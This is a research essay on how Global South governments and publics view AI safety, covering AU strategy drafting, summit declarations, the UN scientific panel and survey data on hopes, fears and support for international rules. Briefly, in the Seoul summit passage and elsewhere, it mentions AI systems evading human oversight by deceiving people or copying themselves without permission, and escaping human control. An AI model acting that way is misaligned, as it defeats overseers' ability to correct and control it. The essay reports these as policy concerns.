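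International organisations and donors have left more traces than anyone else. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) acknowledges "Technical and Financial support" from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. In the final version, the acknowledgement of UNESCO mentions only technical support. That version repeatedly cites UNESCO's work, including its recommendation on AI ethics, its method for assessing a country's readiness for AI, and its advice on teaching people to judge information. These are sensible sources for a strategy about rights and education, but they naturally lead drafters towards bias, privacy and disinformation.

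The AU strategy's list of contributors includes Rachel Adams, who later co-wrote the African agenda for AI safety with Samuel Segun. At least one contributor was therefore familiar with the debate about AI safety, or soon would be. The list doesn't show whether Adams suggested the reference to existential risks, which could have come from almost any of the dozens of contributors from the AU, regional bodies and UN agencies.

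Omilana (2025) reports in *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa* that the Gates Foundation supported the launch of the Africa Declaration, and that the Kenyan company Qhala, Smart Africa and a technology centre in Rwanda helped the countries agree on it. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) adds that leaders at the summit also backed a new Africa AI Council, which is to focus on development priorities in areas such as health. This focus fits the foundation's interests well, but African governments have their own reasons to care about health, so the foundation's support for the launch isn't evidence that it decided the contents.

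The declaration's preamble also cites the "foundational outcomes" of the earlier summits at Bletchley Park, in Seoul and in Paris. The Bletchley outcome was a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm, so 52 African countries have formally acknowledged a text containing such a warning. The connection is weak, because diplomats use preambles to list relevant documents, and the commitments that follow this one are about talent, data, computing power and money.

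### Where newspapers and scientists come in

There is very little direct evidence that press coverage brought extinction warnings into these documents. The only newspaper in the AU strategy's footnotes is Algeria's Le Soir, which the drafters cite for Algeria's own AI strategy. Officials may still read about Hinton without citing the article. A minister who has seen many headlines about AI and human extinction might ask for a paragraph on safety, and the published text would not show why.

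*AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) shows more clearly how journalism can reach policymakers. The paper advises Southern governments on regulating AI and relies heavily on news reports. Danish works for the South Centre, a research organisation whose members are developing countries, but the paper doesn't speak for those governments.

Danish cites the Guardian for OpenAI chief Sam Altman's hope that AI could cure cancer and create "a benevolent superintelligence", then cites the Economist's report that OpenAI expected to burn through $17 billion in 2026. Altman also signed the extinction statement, but Danish uses him here as an example of someone with a financial interest in making AI sound revolutionary. The press brought an AI leader's words into a Southern policy debate, but they were a promise rather than a warning, and Danish treated them as a sales pitch.

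In the paper, Danish also uses "frontier" differently from the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, who saw it as a place where companies might need to slow down. Danish sees it as a place from which poorer countries have been excluded, and wants universities and research organisations in developing countries to support the development of frontier AI models and direct them to the public good.

Scientific reports should be a better source than newspapers, because governments can help commission them and can question the authors. Bengio chaired the 100 experts who produced the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Its advisers came from 30 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and from the UN and the European Union. The report appeared too late for the AU's strategy. South Africa's drafters could have used it, but the first eight chapters of their draft rely instead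 on standards from the OECD, UNESCO and the US standards institute.

Even when a country has an adviser, its ministries may not read the report. An adviser from Nairobi may know the evidence on loss of control very well while a different team, with a different deadline, writes the national strategy. This is probably a common reason for the gap between what a government hears at international meetings and what it plans at home.

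### What governments have signed

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories. Brazil, India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Turkey also signed. The declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and mentions problems with controlling them.

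At the summit, these governments therefore accepted a stronger description of the danger than the AU adopted eight months later. But Britain organised the summit and led the drafting, and a small delegation has little reason to refuse to sign a text that every major power supports. The signers promised to study the risks together and develop policies suited to their own countries, and none agreed to stop or delay any AI system.

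A statement by ministers in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to setting a limit. Its signers included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia and the Philippines. They recognised that a system might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission, and said they intended to identify thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. A regulator could enforce such a threshold. But the Paris summit the following February, which was supposed to advance this work, ended without agreed thresholds.

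Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founders were all rich countries or the European Union, and Kenya joined before it had an institute of its own. Members share methods for testing AI, and Kenyan officials gain access to people who examine frontier models. That access could be more useful than another declaration, though it doesn't give them power over any company.

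The emphasis had changed by February 2026, when India hosted the fourth summit in the series. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, while India called its own the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, the planet and progress. More than 80 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that focused on access to AI, skills, economic growth and voluntary cooperation. Danish, writing during the summit, saw it as an opportunity for developing countries to make the rules reflect their needs.

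The summit series moved away from catastrophic risk a year before New Delhi, at the Paris summit that France chaired with India, and the US government had little interest in new limits. India's preferences fitted a change that was also happening in rich countries, so the New Delhi summit isn't proof that the Global South is uninterested in safety.

### A panel is not a limit

Countries in the Global South have given their broadest support to AI governance through the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The first dialogue was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026.

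Governments that voted for the panel supported a shared source of evidence, and perhaps the principle that the UN should provide it, but they were not voting for limits on frontier AI. The panel's reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and its mandate excludes military uses. Its scientists couldn't order anyone to stop training a model, even if they concluded that the next generation of models could escape human control.

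Supporting a limit means accepting a rule that could delay or block a system, such as compulsory testing before release or a cap on dangerous abilities. By this standard, Bletchley, the safety network, New Delhi and the UN panel are forums rather than limits. The planned thresholds from Seoul would have been the start of a limit. The AU's ethics board could also be one if the AU creates it and gives it the power to refuse an application.

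A poorer country has good reasons to want a forum first. The AU complains that most meetings on AI take place in cities in developed countries, that travel is expensive, and that African experts often lack information about which events matter. A government that is rarely present when others write the rules has reason to worry that a limit will protect the companies already ahead, and it may also fear losing access to cheap and useful models. Danish describes a bind at home, where governments face known and unknown risks from using AI if they act too quickly, and risk stifling innovation and being left behind if they act too slowly.

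A rule that applied only to the most capable models would place few direct burdens on most African economies, because none of their companies builds such models. The governments of Nigeria or Ghana could therefore support one and ask for something in return, such as a share of computing power or a role in the testing. They have mostly asked for computing power without the rule, which suggests that preventing extinction is a low priority in their negotiations. It might also mean that nobody has offered them the exchange. Abungu and colleagues wanted Southern countries to press for influence as a coalition, and a bargain like this would be one way to do it.

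The September 2026 joint statement by heads of state, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, at least calls for control in its title, which none of the earlier summit declarations did. A Global South leader's signature on it is better evidence of support for limits than a vote for the UN panel. A stronger test will come when a proposed rule requires governments to give something up, for example when one has to choose between backing a delay and getting early access to the delayed model.

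## What the public in these countries fears and expects

Kenya helped found the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. Within months, 49% of Kenyan adults told interviewers they had heard or read nothing at all about AI, and only 12% had heard a lot. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports these figures from a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation.

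Awareness of AI tends to be higher in richer countries. Around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India. The correlation between a country's GDP per person and the share of adults who had heard a lot was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

The table shows results for seven Global South countries, with the United States for comparison. All figures are percentages of adults. The last four columns cover a separate question about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel.

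| Country | Heard a lot | Heard nothing | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | Equally both | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 12 | 49 | 17 | 31 | 43 | 10 |
| Nigeria | 17 | 32 | 20 | 24 | 36 | 20 |
| South Africa | 30 | 34 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 10 |
| India | 14 | 35 | 16 | 19 | 39 | 26 |
| Indonesia | 18 | 43 | 14 | 32 | 49 | 5 |
| Brazil | 22 | 30 | 10 | 48 | 37 | 5 |
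| Mexico | 19 | 27 | 13 | 35 | 47 | 6 |
| United States | 47 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 38 | 1 |

Many people gave an opinion about AI without having heard of it. In Kenya, at least 39% of adults did so, since 49% had heard nothing about AI and only 10% gave no answer about their feelings. They probably relied on the interviewer's introduction, which described AI as designed to learn tasks people typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Their concern or excitement is therefore almost no evidence of how Kenyans react to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings.

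Differences in how readily people admit to having no opinion also make Nigerians, South Africans and Kenyans look less alike in the table than they are. The table shows 24% of Nigerians mainly concerned, against 31% of Kenyans, but twice as many Nigerians gave no answer. Among people who did answer, about 30% were mainly concerned in Nigeria, 33% in South Africa and 34% in Kenya.

Africa's young populations don't close the awareness gap either. Only 14% of Kenyans under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with about a fifth of young Nigerians and Indians and about a third of young Brazilians and Mexicans. These shares have probably risen since, as Pew's next survey, which covered 37 countries, found growing awareness (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

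### Who answers an online survey

Pew interviewed people face to face in all seven Southern countries in the table, and by telephone in most of the rich countries. Face-to-face interviews are slow and expensive, but they let pollsters include people who have no internet connection or can't read.

Most other international surveys of opinion about AI are cheaper because people fill them in online. A company typically builds a panel of volunteers who answer questionnaires for small rewards. Volunteers need a phone or computer, money for data, and enough education to read the questions, often in English or another official language. In Nigeria or Kenya, people who meet these conditions are more likely to live in a city, have finished secondary school and be fairly young.

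Pollsters try to correct for this by *weighting*, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population's mix of ages, sexes and regions. If a panel has too few women from northern Nigeria, for example, each woman's answers count for more. But the women on the panel are all online and willing to take surveys, so weighting can't show what their offline neighbours think.

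*Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts the use of AI at work above 80% in Nigeria, India and Egypt. Yet in an earlier Pew survey, about a third of adults in Nigeria and India said they had heard nothing about AI. Both figures may be accurate if the first covers employees who answer surveys online. Pew's figure also covers people such as market traders in Kano, who are almost certainly left out of the Stanford figure.

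Online samples probably also overstate how hopeful a country is about AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, while people with less education are generally more concerned. A panel with too many heavy internet users and too few people with less education will lean towards optimism.

Online surveys are useful for studying the effects of news because the people who answer them are also the most likely to have seen a headline about an Anthropic researcher's resignation. But it is a mistake to describe their answers as the views of "Nigerians". Face-to-face interviews have a different weakness, since some people give the interviewer the answer they think is polite.

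### How Nigerians can be both hopeful and afraid

The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a study published in June 2026. Nigeria was the most hopeful about AI, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, while the United States and Canada came last, according to Zhang and Johnson in *AI becomes a top global concern*. The ranking uses the share of people who expect AI to make society better minus the share who expect it to make society worse.

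*Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, by the research consultancy GlobeScan, seems to give a different picture. GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets in July and August 2025 and published separate results for Gen Z, the youngest generation of adults. In Nigeria, 28% of Gen Z respondents called the dangers of AI "very serious", as did 34% in Kenya, 39% in South Africa and 40% in India.

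The two results are compatible because the pollsters asked about different things. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) explains that Public First asked whether AI would make things better or worse for respondents themselves, for society and for the next generation, so people had to weigh the good against the bad. GlobeScan gave people a list of possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", and asked how serious each one was. That question leaves out the benefits. In the same way, most Nigerians would presumably agree that cars have made life better and that road deaths are a very serious problem.

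The hopeful and the fearful could be different people. If 28% of young Nigerians call the dangers very serious, the other 72% are enough to form a hopeful majority.

Other countries show even more clearly that the two questions measure different attitudes, so a journalist can't infer a country's place in one ranking from its place in the other. In GlobeScan's survey, young Indians and young Americans were tied as the most likely to call the dangers very serious, at 40%, but India was among the most hopeful countries in Public First's poll and the United States was among the least. Only 18% of Gen Z in France called the dangers very serious, yet the French were among the gloomiest about AI's effect on society.

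Part of the variation may come from how people use rating scales. In Pew's survey, 71% of Indians had "a lot" of trust in their own country to regulate AI, compared with 7% of Japanese. Japan also had the lowest share of "very serious" answers in GlobeScan's survey, at 12%. Indians may have both more trust and more fear, but they may also choose the strongest option more readily whatever the subject.

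The differences between African countries in GlobeScan's figures are also less certain than they look. GlobeScan surveyed about 970 people per market. If a quarter of them were Gen Z, each figure is based on roughly 240 people and has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Chance could therefore explain the gap between Nigeria and Kenya, though probably not the one between Nigeria and South Africa.

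Brazil was the fourth most hopeful country in Public First's poll, but 48% of Brazilians told Pew in 2025 that they were mainly concerned about AI, almost the same share as in the United States. The wording explains some of the difference, since Pew asked about feelings rather than expected results, and a person can dislike having AI everywhere but still expect it to help the economy. The survey method probably matters too, because Pew's interviewers reached Brazilians who are rarely online, while Public First presumably polled over the internet, as it usually does.

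### Opposite headlines in the same week

Two large surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026 show how much a result depends on the answer choices. Pew and Gallup, another American polling company, each covered 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's countries. A Russian summary, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), reports that more people were concerned than excited in most of Pew's countries.

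Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited about AI, and this is often the most popular choice. Comparisons between the concerned and the excited leave these people out, though many of them might report positive feelings if asked in another way. An editor in Accra could therefore accurately report that the world is worried about AI or that it is hopeful, depending on which press release arrived first.

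Gallup and Pew agree much more about where people are worried. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Pew also found concern especially widespread in high-income countries.

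Ghana and Nigeria were among the few places in Pew's 2026 survey where people mainly excited about AI outnumbered those mainly concerned, but only 27% of Ghanaians and 25% of Nigerians were mainly excited. The excited also outnumbered the concerned in Bangladesh, but it would be misleading to call the country optimistic. Only 10% of Bangladeshis were mainly excited and even fewer were mainly concerned, so about 80% or more must have felt both equally or given no answer.

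Concern in Brazil rose from 48% to 52% between the two Pew surveys. In Nigeria, the concerned slightly outnumbered the excited in the first survey, and the reverse was true in the second. Changes of four or five points can occur by chance in national surveys of ordinary size, so neither shift is strong evidence of a trend.

Mixed feelings are also common among the young. The polling company Ipsos (2026) found in its 32-country *AI Monitor* that, on average, 56% of people under 35 were excited about AI's potential and 52% were nervous. These total 108%, so at least 8% felt both, and the real overlap is probably much larger. Ipsos also found that attitudes have changed little since they shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared.

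People in emerging economies seem to be more hopeful about AI because they expect more benefits rather than fewer dangers. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that half of respondents in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones. Views and experiences of the risks were similar across countries, but people in emerging economies were more likely to expect benefits and to say they had already experienced some.

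Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds the same broad pattern, with Southeast Asians the most optimistic and North Americans and Europeans more sceptical. Its chapter on public opinion draws on surveys by Ipsos, Pew and the University of Melbourne, among others, so an article that cites the report and Ipsos as two separate surveys is partly counting the same answers twice.

Companies with an interest in the answers also pay for surveys. In autumn 2025, Ipsos interviewed about 21,000 adults online for Google in 21 countries, including India and Brazil. A client can choose to ask more about helpful uses of AI than about losing control of it, though it can't easily dictate what people answer.

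### Jobs, inequality and learning

Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs would not surprise most people in rich countries. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76% of Australians and South Koreans and 71% of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Nigeria was the only country where slightly more people expected a net gain in jobs (27%) than a net loss (26%).

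A one-point lead in a survey like this is a tie. The other 47% of Nigerians must have expected little difference or had no opinion. Many of them probably didn't know what to expect, since so many Nigerians had heard nothing about AI a year earlier. That is a reasonable answer, because economists don't know either.

The low Nigerian figure also fits the country's economy. A market food seller has less reason to fear losing work to a chatbot than an office worker in Sydney does. Zhang and Johnson note that worries about AI replacing white-collar and entry-level jobs were especially strong in advanced economies. So Nigerians may understand the warning and be judging their own prospects sensibly.

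In Pew's survey, younger people were more likely than older people to expect job losses, although in 2025 they had generally been more enthusiastic about AI in daily life.

Fear of inequality is more widespread. In all 37 countries Pew surveyed, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. Pakistanis were the most hopeful, but only 24% of them thought the gap would shrink. A newspaper story about who will profit from AI would therefore address an existing worry almost anywhere, even in Nigeria, where the public is evenly divided about jobs.

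Nearly 80% of the young people in a 2026 survey by the charity Restless Development, with Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge, expected AI to improve their learning. Such expectations can be wrong. The Turkish students whose practice scores rose with an ordinary chatbot later did worse in an exam they took without it.

A person could consistently expect AI to improve students' marks, reduce the number of jobs and carry a small chance of catastrophe. A survey answer about AI in learning therefore doesn't show what the respondent expects for work or thinks about extinction. Headlines such as "African youth optimistic about AI" obscure this by presenting an answer about one use of AI as a view of the whole technology.

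### Few pollsters ask about extinction

Pew's 2025 report covers awareness of AI, feelings about AI in daily life, and trust in governments to regulate it, but it includes no question about extinction. GlobeScan's phrase "the dangers of artificial intelligence" could mean human extinction to one person and fake videos to another, so someone who answers "very serious" may never have heard of an extinction warning.

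In Public First's poll, loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common concerns, along with lost jobs and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. But Zhang and Johnson report this for all 15 countries together, eight of which are rich, so it doesn't show that loss of control is a common fear in Nigeria or India. People may also get the idea from films like *The Terminator* as easily as from researchers like Geoffrey Hinton.

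The few poll questions directly about catastrophic AI risk cover a small number of countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 questions from 50 countries, groups 13 questions under concern over extinction or catastrophe and 12 under superintelligence and loss of control. Each group covers ten countries. Another group of five questions, on whether people think AI poses an extinction risk, covers only two.

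Average agreement is 49% for the questions about concern over extinction or catastrophe, 62% for those about loss of control, and 28% for those about extinction risk. These groups of questions cover different countries, so the averages are not strictly comparable. But the order makes sense, because being concerned about a possibility takes less conviction than believing in it.

Believing that AI could cause human extinction may have little effect on people's priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two.

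This is the distinction behind agenda-setting. A warning can convince someone that a danger is real without making it matter more to her than the price of food. The wording of the survey question again makes a big difference. Just over a third of Public First's respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns, but the question covered the next five years, which gives a distant worry a better chance of being chosen.

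Surveys of Americans may not show what Kenyans or Indians think about AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of mostly American, British and other Western surveys, cautions against generalising its findings to other regions. A good African survey would need face-to-face interviews, a short, neutral explanation of AI, and separate questions on whether people have heard the warning, whether they believe it, and how important they think it is compared with other problems.

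### Is local news the reason for the hope?

African and other Southern newspapers tend to cover AI more hopefully than Western ones, and people in several Southern countries are more hopeful about it than Westerners. The surveys don't show that the coverage causes this hope, because most of them don't record what respondents have read.

About a third of adults in Nigeria, South Africa and India, and about half in Kenya, told Pew in 2025 that they had heard or read nothing at all about AI, so news coverage of it can't have persuaded them. Those who had heard of AI may have learned about it from a relative, a phone advertisement or a chatbot rather than from the news. Editors may also be responding to their readers, since newspapers have good commercial reasons to print hopeful stories where people are hopeful about AI.

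In many of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, for example, 39% of them were, compared with 19% of people who had heard a little. But people in rich countries, who have generally heard more about AI, are on the whole more worried than people elsewhere. Hearing about AI therefore doesn't simply make people hopeful or afraid, since either explanation would fit only one of these patterns.

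Other differences could easily produce both patterns. Within a country, people who have heard a lot about AI tend to be younger and better educated, and they may like it because they use it. Between countries, people differ in how much they stand to gain. A chatbot that answers medical questions helps someone who lives hours from a doctor more than someone who lives near a clinic.

Trust in government may help explain why Indians are hopeful about AI, but it doesn't seem to explain Nigerians' hope. In 19 of the countries in Pew's 2025 survey, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it. In India, 89% of people had that trust, but only 46% did in Nigeria.

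These surveys were also conducted too early to measure any effect of the latest warnings' coverage on African or Indian opinion. Pew's interviews for the 2026 survey ran from February to June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). They ended before AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* in July and before Jacob Coxon's resignation made headlines in Lagos and Mumbai in September.

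## Whether coverage changes support for international safety rules

A news story about the risk of extinction from AI can build support for a treaty only if people see the warning, remember it and believe it. They also have to conclude that countries should limit AI together, instead of deciding to learn a skill or leave the matter to their own government. For their support to affect policy, their government then has to act on it. Most of the research covers the middle steps, and much of it comes from rich countries.

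A hypothetical example shows how quickly the effect of coverage can shrink. Suppose half of a country's adults come across a warning, a third of those remember it, half of those believe it, and a quarter of the believers come to favour international rules as a result. The coverage would then have changed the minds of about 2% of adults. An ordinary national poll, with a margin of error of about three points, would probably miss this change, although 2% of Indian adults is about 20 million people.

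### Meeting, remembering and believing a warning

Many people never encounter a warning. About half of Kenyan adults had heard or read nothing about AI in early 2025, and African outlets mentioned existential risks less often than outlets elsewhere. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter and the extinction statement made headlines, and after the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are only a rough measure of interest, since people can read an article without searching for anything afterwards. No survey seems to have asked Kenyans or Indians whether they recall a particular warning.

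The best evidence on memory concerns warnings about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned some to read an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs, with a promise to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. In the control group, which read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points.

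About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 750 people. With groups that size, the researchers could have detected an effect that had lasted in full, but could easily have missed one half as large. Donald Trump had also been elected and the German government had collapsed in the meantime. Still, these participants had paid closer attention than most newspaper readers do, because they had to answer questions about the statement correctly to continue. The experiment doesn't show what happens when people see the same warning every month.

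An hour-long event in person can change people's beliefs about the risk of extinction from AI. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who criticized the "softpedaling" in *Pacing the Frontier*, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

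Most readers of a first article in Lagos or Lucknow would also be newcomers, but the study is weak evidence about them. Its participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, it had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write it. Participants may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Readers spend only a few minutes on a news article and, unlike people at a talk, cannot ask questions.

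Reading seems to have less effect. AI experts who read articles on AI safety for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, however, made Americans see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, so a short text can shift beliefs at least briefly. Experts have probably heard most of the arguments already, which would explain part of the difference.

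Learning about AI does not automatically make people want more rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of attitudes towards the European Union's rules, found that interest in AI and actively seeking information shaped people's awareness of the rules. Their support depended more on trust, perceived risk and whether they thought current rules went far enough. An informative article could therefore make readers aware of a treaty without leading them to support it.

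### How many people want international rules

*Existential threats* provides an early measure, from an August 2024 survey of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, commissioned the survey, in which 65% of respondents supported more international governance of AI. The published summary doesn't break this figure down by country, and the five national samples it lists add up to about 200 fewer people than the total. But even if every American respondent had agreed, average support in the other four countries would have been about 56%.

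Respondents also supported international action on other issues, with 77% in favour of a pandemic treaty and 69% in favour of total nuclear disarmament. Many of them presumably favour cooperation in general, so anything they had read about AI may have had little effect on the 65% figure. Far more people worried about automation taking jobs (81%) than supported more governance.

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the full report of a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports that an average of 76% agreed that international law should regulate AI, with national figures between 60% and 86%. The average is eleven points higher than the figure in the Elders' survey, but this doesn't show that support grew, because the two studies used different questions in different countries.

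Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to agree. They could endorse regulation by their own government, by industry, by both together and by a new independent body, and between 64% and 71% endorsed each. The Indian answers show that such opinions can be only loosely consistent. Only 48% of Indians agreed that AI regulation was needed, the lowest share in the study, yet at least 60% agreed that international law should regulate AI. So at least 12% supported regulating AI through international law without having agreed that regulation was needed. Perhaps they meant that if anybody regulates AI, it should be all countries together.

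Many people in the Global South also think the existing rules are good enough. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the study's factsheet for Nigeria, reports that 71% believed regulation was required and 70% believed current safeguards were sufficient, although only 27% knew of any AI rules in their country. Nigerians who say they support regulation may therefore be approving of rules they assume already exist. In India and Egypt, most people even thought there was too much AI regulation.

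The University of Melbourne and KPMG study also comes close to a before-and-after test of the 2023 warnings, because it compared 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. The share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41%, with especially large falls in Brazil (71% to 44%) and India (72% to 55%). But the share who believed regulation was needed was 71% in both years.

So people became more worried, but no more in favour of regulation, over two years that included the pause letter, the extinction statement and ChatGPT's release. The comparison can't separate the effects of the letter and statement from those of ChatGPT. The question also covered regulation of any kind, so support for international limits could have risen without the survey showing it. Long-running surveys would help, but Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*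 notes that they are scarce.

None of these figures measures support for a rule that could delay a frontier model. The Melbourne questions were about particular applications of AI, and the Elders' question was about governance in general. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of likely American voters, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the pollsters described it. A Kenyan who favours "international governance" might have in mind fair trade in data or a UN training fund, and might oppose a rule that kept the newest model out of Kenya for a year.

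### Which agreements people choose

A *conjoint experiment* makes people choose between options instead of approving everything. Researchers randomly assign features to two invented proposals and ask which one a person prefers. From thousands of these choices, they can estimate how much each feature raises a proposal's chance of being chosen, because proposals with the feature don't otherwise differ systematically from those without it.

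Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, used this method with 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Their proposals for international AI agreements varied in four ways:

- **Membership:** 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries.
- **Leadership:** the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together.
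- **Enforcement:** global, by several countries, domestic, or none.
- **Subject:** user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risk in general.

People most preferred agreements with broad membership, and they also liked some form of enforcement. Across the countries, they preferred the UN as leader. Putting India and Brazil in charge therefore doesn't raise support above what it is under the UN, though it might be more popular than putting the United States or China in charge. This somewhat weakens the case that a Southern coalition would make safety rules more popular. But India was the only lower-income country in the sample, and Brazilians and Africans might answer differently.

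A focus on jobs didn't win the most support either. When the researchers asked people directly about their worries, they most often named autonomous weapons and job losses, but proposals to protect user data got more support. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may think international rules work better for privacy. That makes sense, since a treaty can more easily forbid a company from selling medical records than protect a clerk's job.

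A newer experiment includes two more Southern countries. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The proposals in the survey aimed at safety or innovation, were written by governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Each person made nine choices about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

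The table combines their results with the Melbourne study's figures on existing rules.

| Country | Think current AI rules are adequate (University of Melbourne and KPMG) | Average agreement that AI needs regulation, from 1 to 7 (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Preferred author of the rules (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Preferred level (Lundgren and Tallberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 54% | 5.28 | Technology firms, slightly | International |
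| India | 73% | 4.77 | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | 52% | 5.07 | No clear preference | International |
| China | 69% | 5.59 | Government | National |
| United States | 29% | 5.40 | Government | No clear preference |

Of the seven publics surveyed, Indians and South Africans were the least convinced that AI needs regulation, yet they preferred international rules to national ones. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, by contrast, reports that support for government regulation of AI was strongest in Africa and the Middle East. Both results could be right, because South Africa alone can't represent Africa.

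The Pew Research Center found that about two-thirds or more of South Africans trusted their country to regulate AI, so distrust of their own state doesn't fully explain their preference for international rules. They may think that even a competent South African government can't control a company in California.

Across all seven countries, making a proposal international instead of national raised its chance of selection by only about three percentage points, compared with 12 points for aiming it at safety instead of innovation.

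People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety over innovation more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed less on whether rules should be national or international. That choice depended more on whether people supported international cooperation in general, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty. This suggests that a frightening article could make readers want safer AI without making them want a treaty. But the comparison is between people who already held different views, so it can't prove what an article would do.

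People may not need to fear AI to support international safety rules. Li (2025), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found in surveys of Americans and Chinese that people who saw AI as beneficial and supported international cooperation trusted a wider range of organisations and countries, including rivals, to govern it. Readers in Lagos who are hopeful about AI might be as willing to back shared rules as those who fear it, provided the rules don't look like an attempt to withhold the technology.

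The conjoint experiment's figures for Global South countries warrant some caution. Lundgren and Tallberg used online panels, and only about 5% of their Indian respondents had little education. They weighted some Indian respondents more than 17 times as heavily as the average respondent. More than half of the Indian respondents failed a deliberately difficult attention check, but the results changed little when the researchers excluded people who failed.

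### From public opinion to government action

Governments don't always follow such preferences. Americans in the same experiment preferred safety to innovation and government rules to self-regulation, but US policy has emphasised innovation and leadership by the market.

One reason may be that voters rarely rank AI among their main concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome. This would leave an African government free to follow donors, companies or its own diplomats. Kenya and Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration without visible public demand, so a warning can influence officials even when the public is indifferent.

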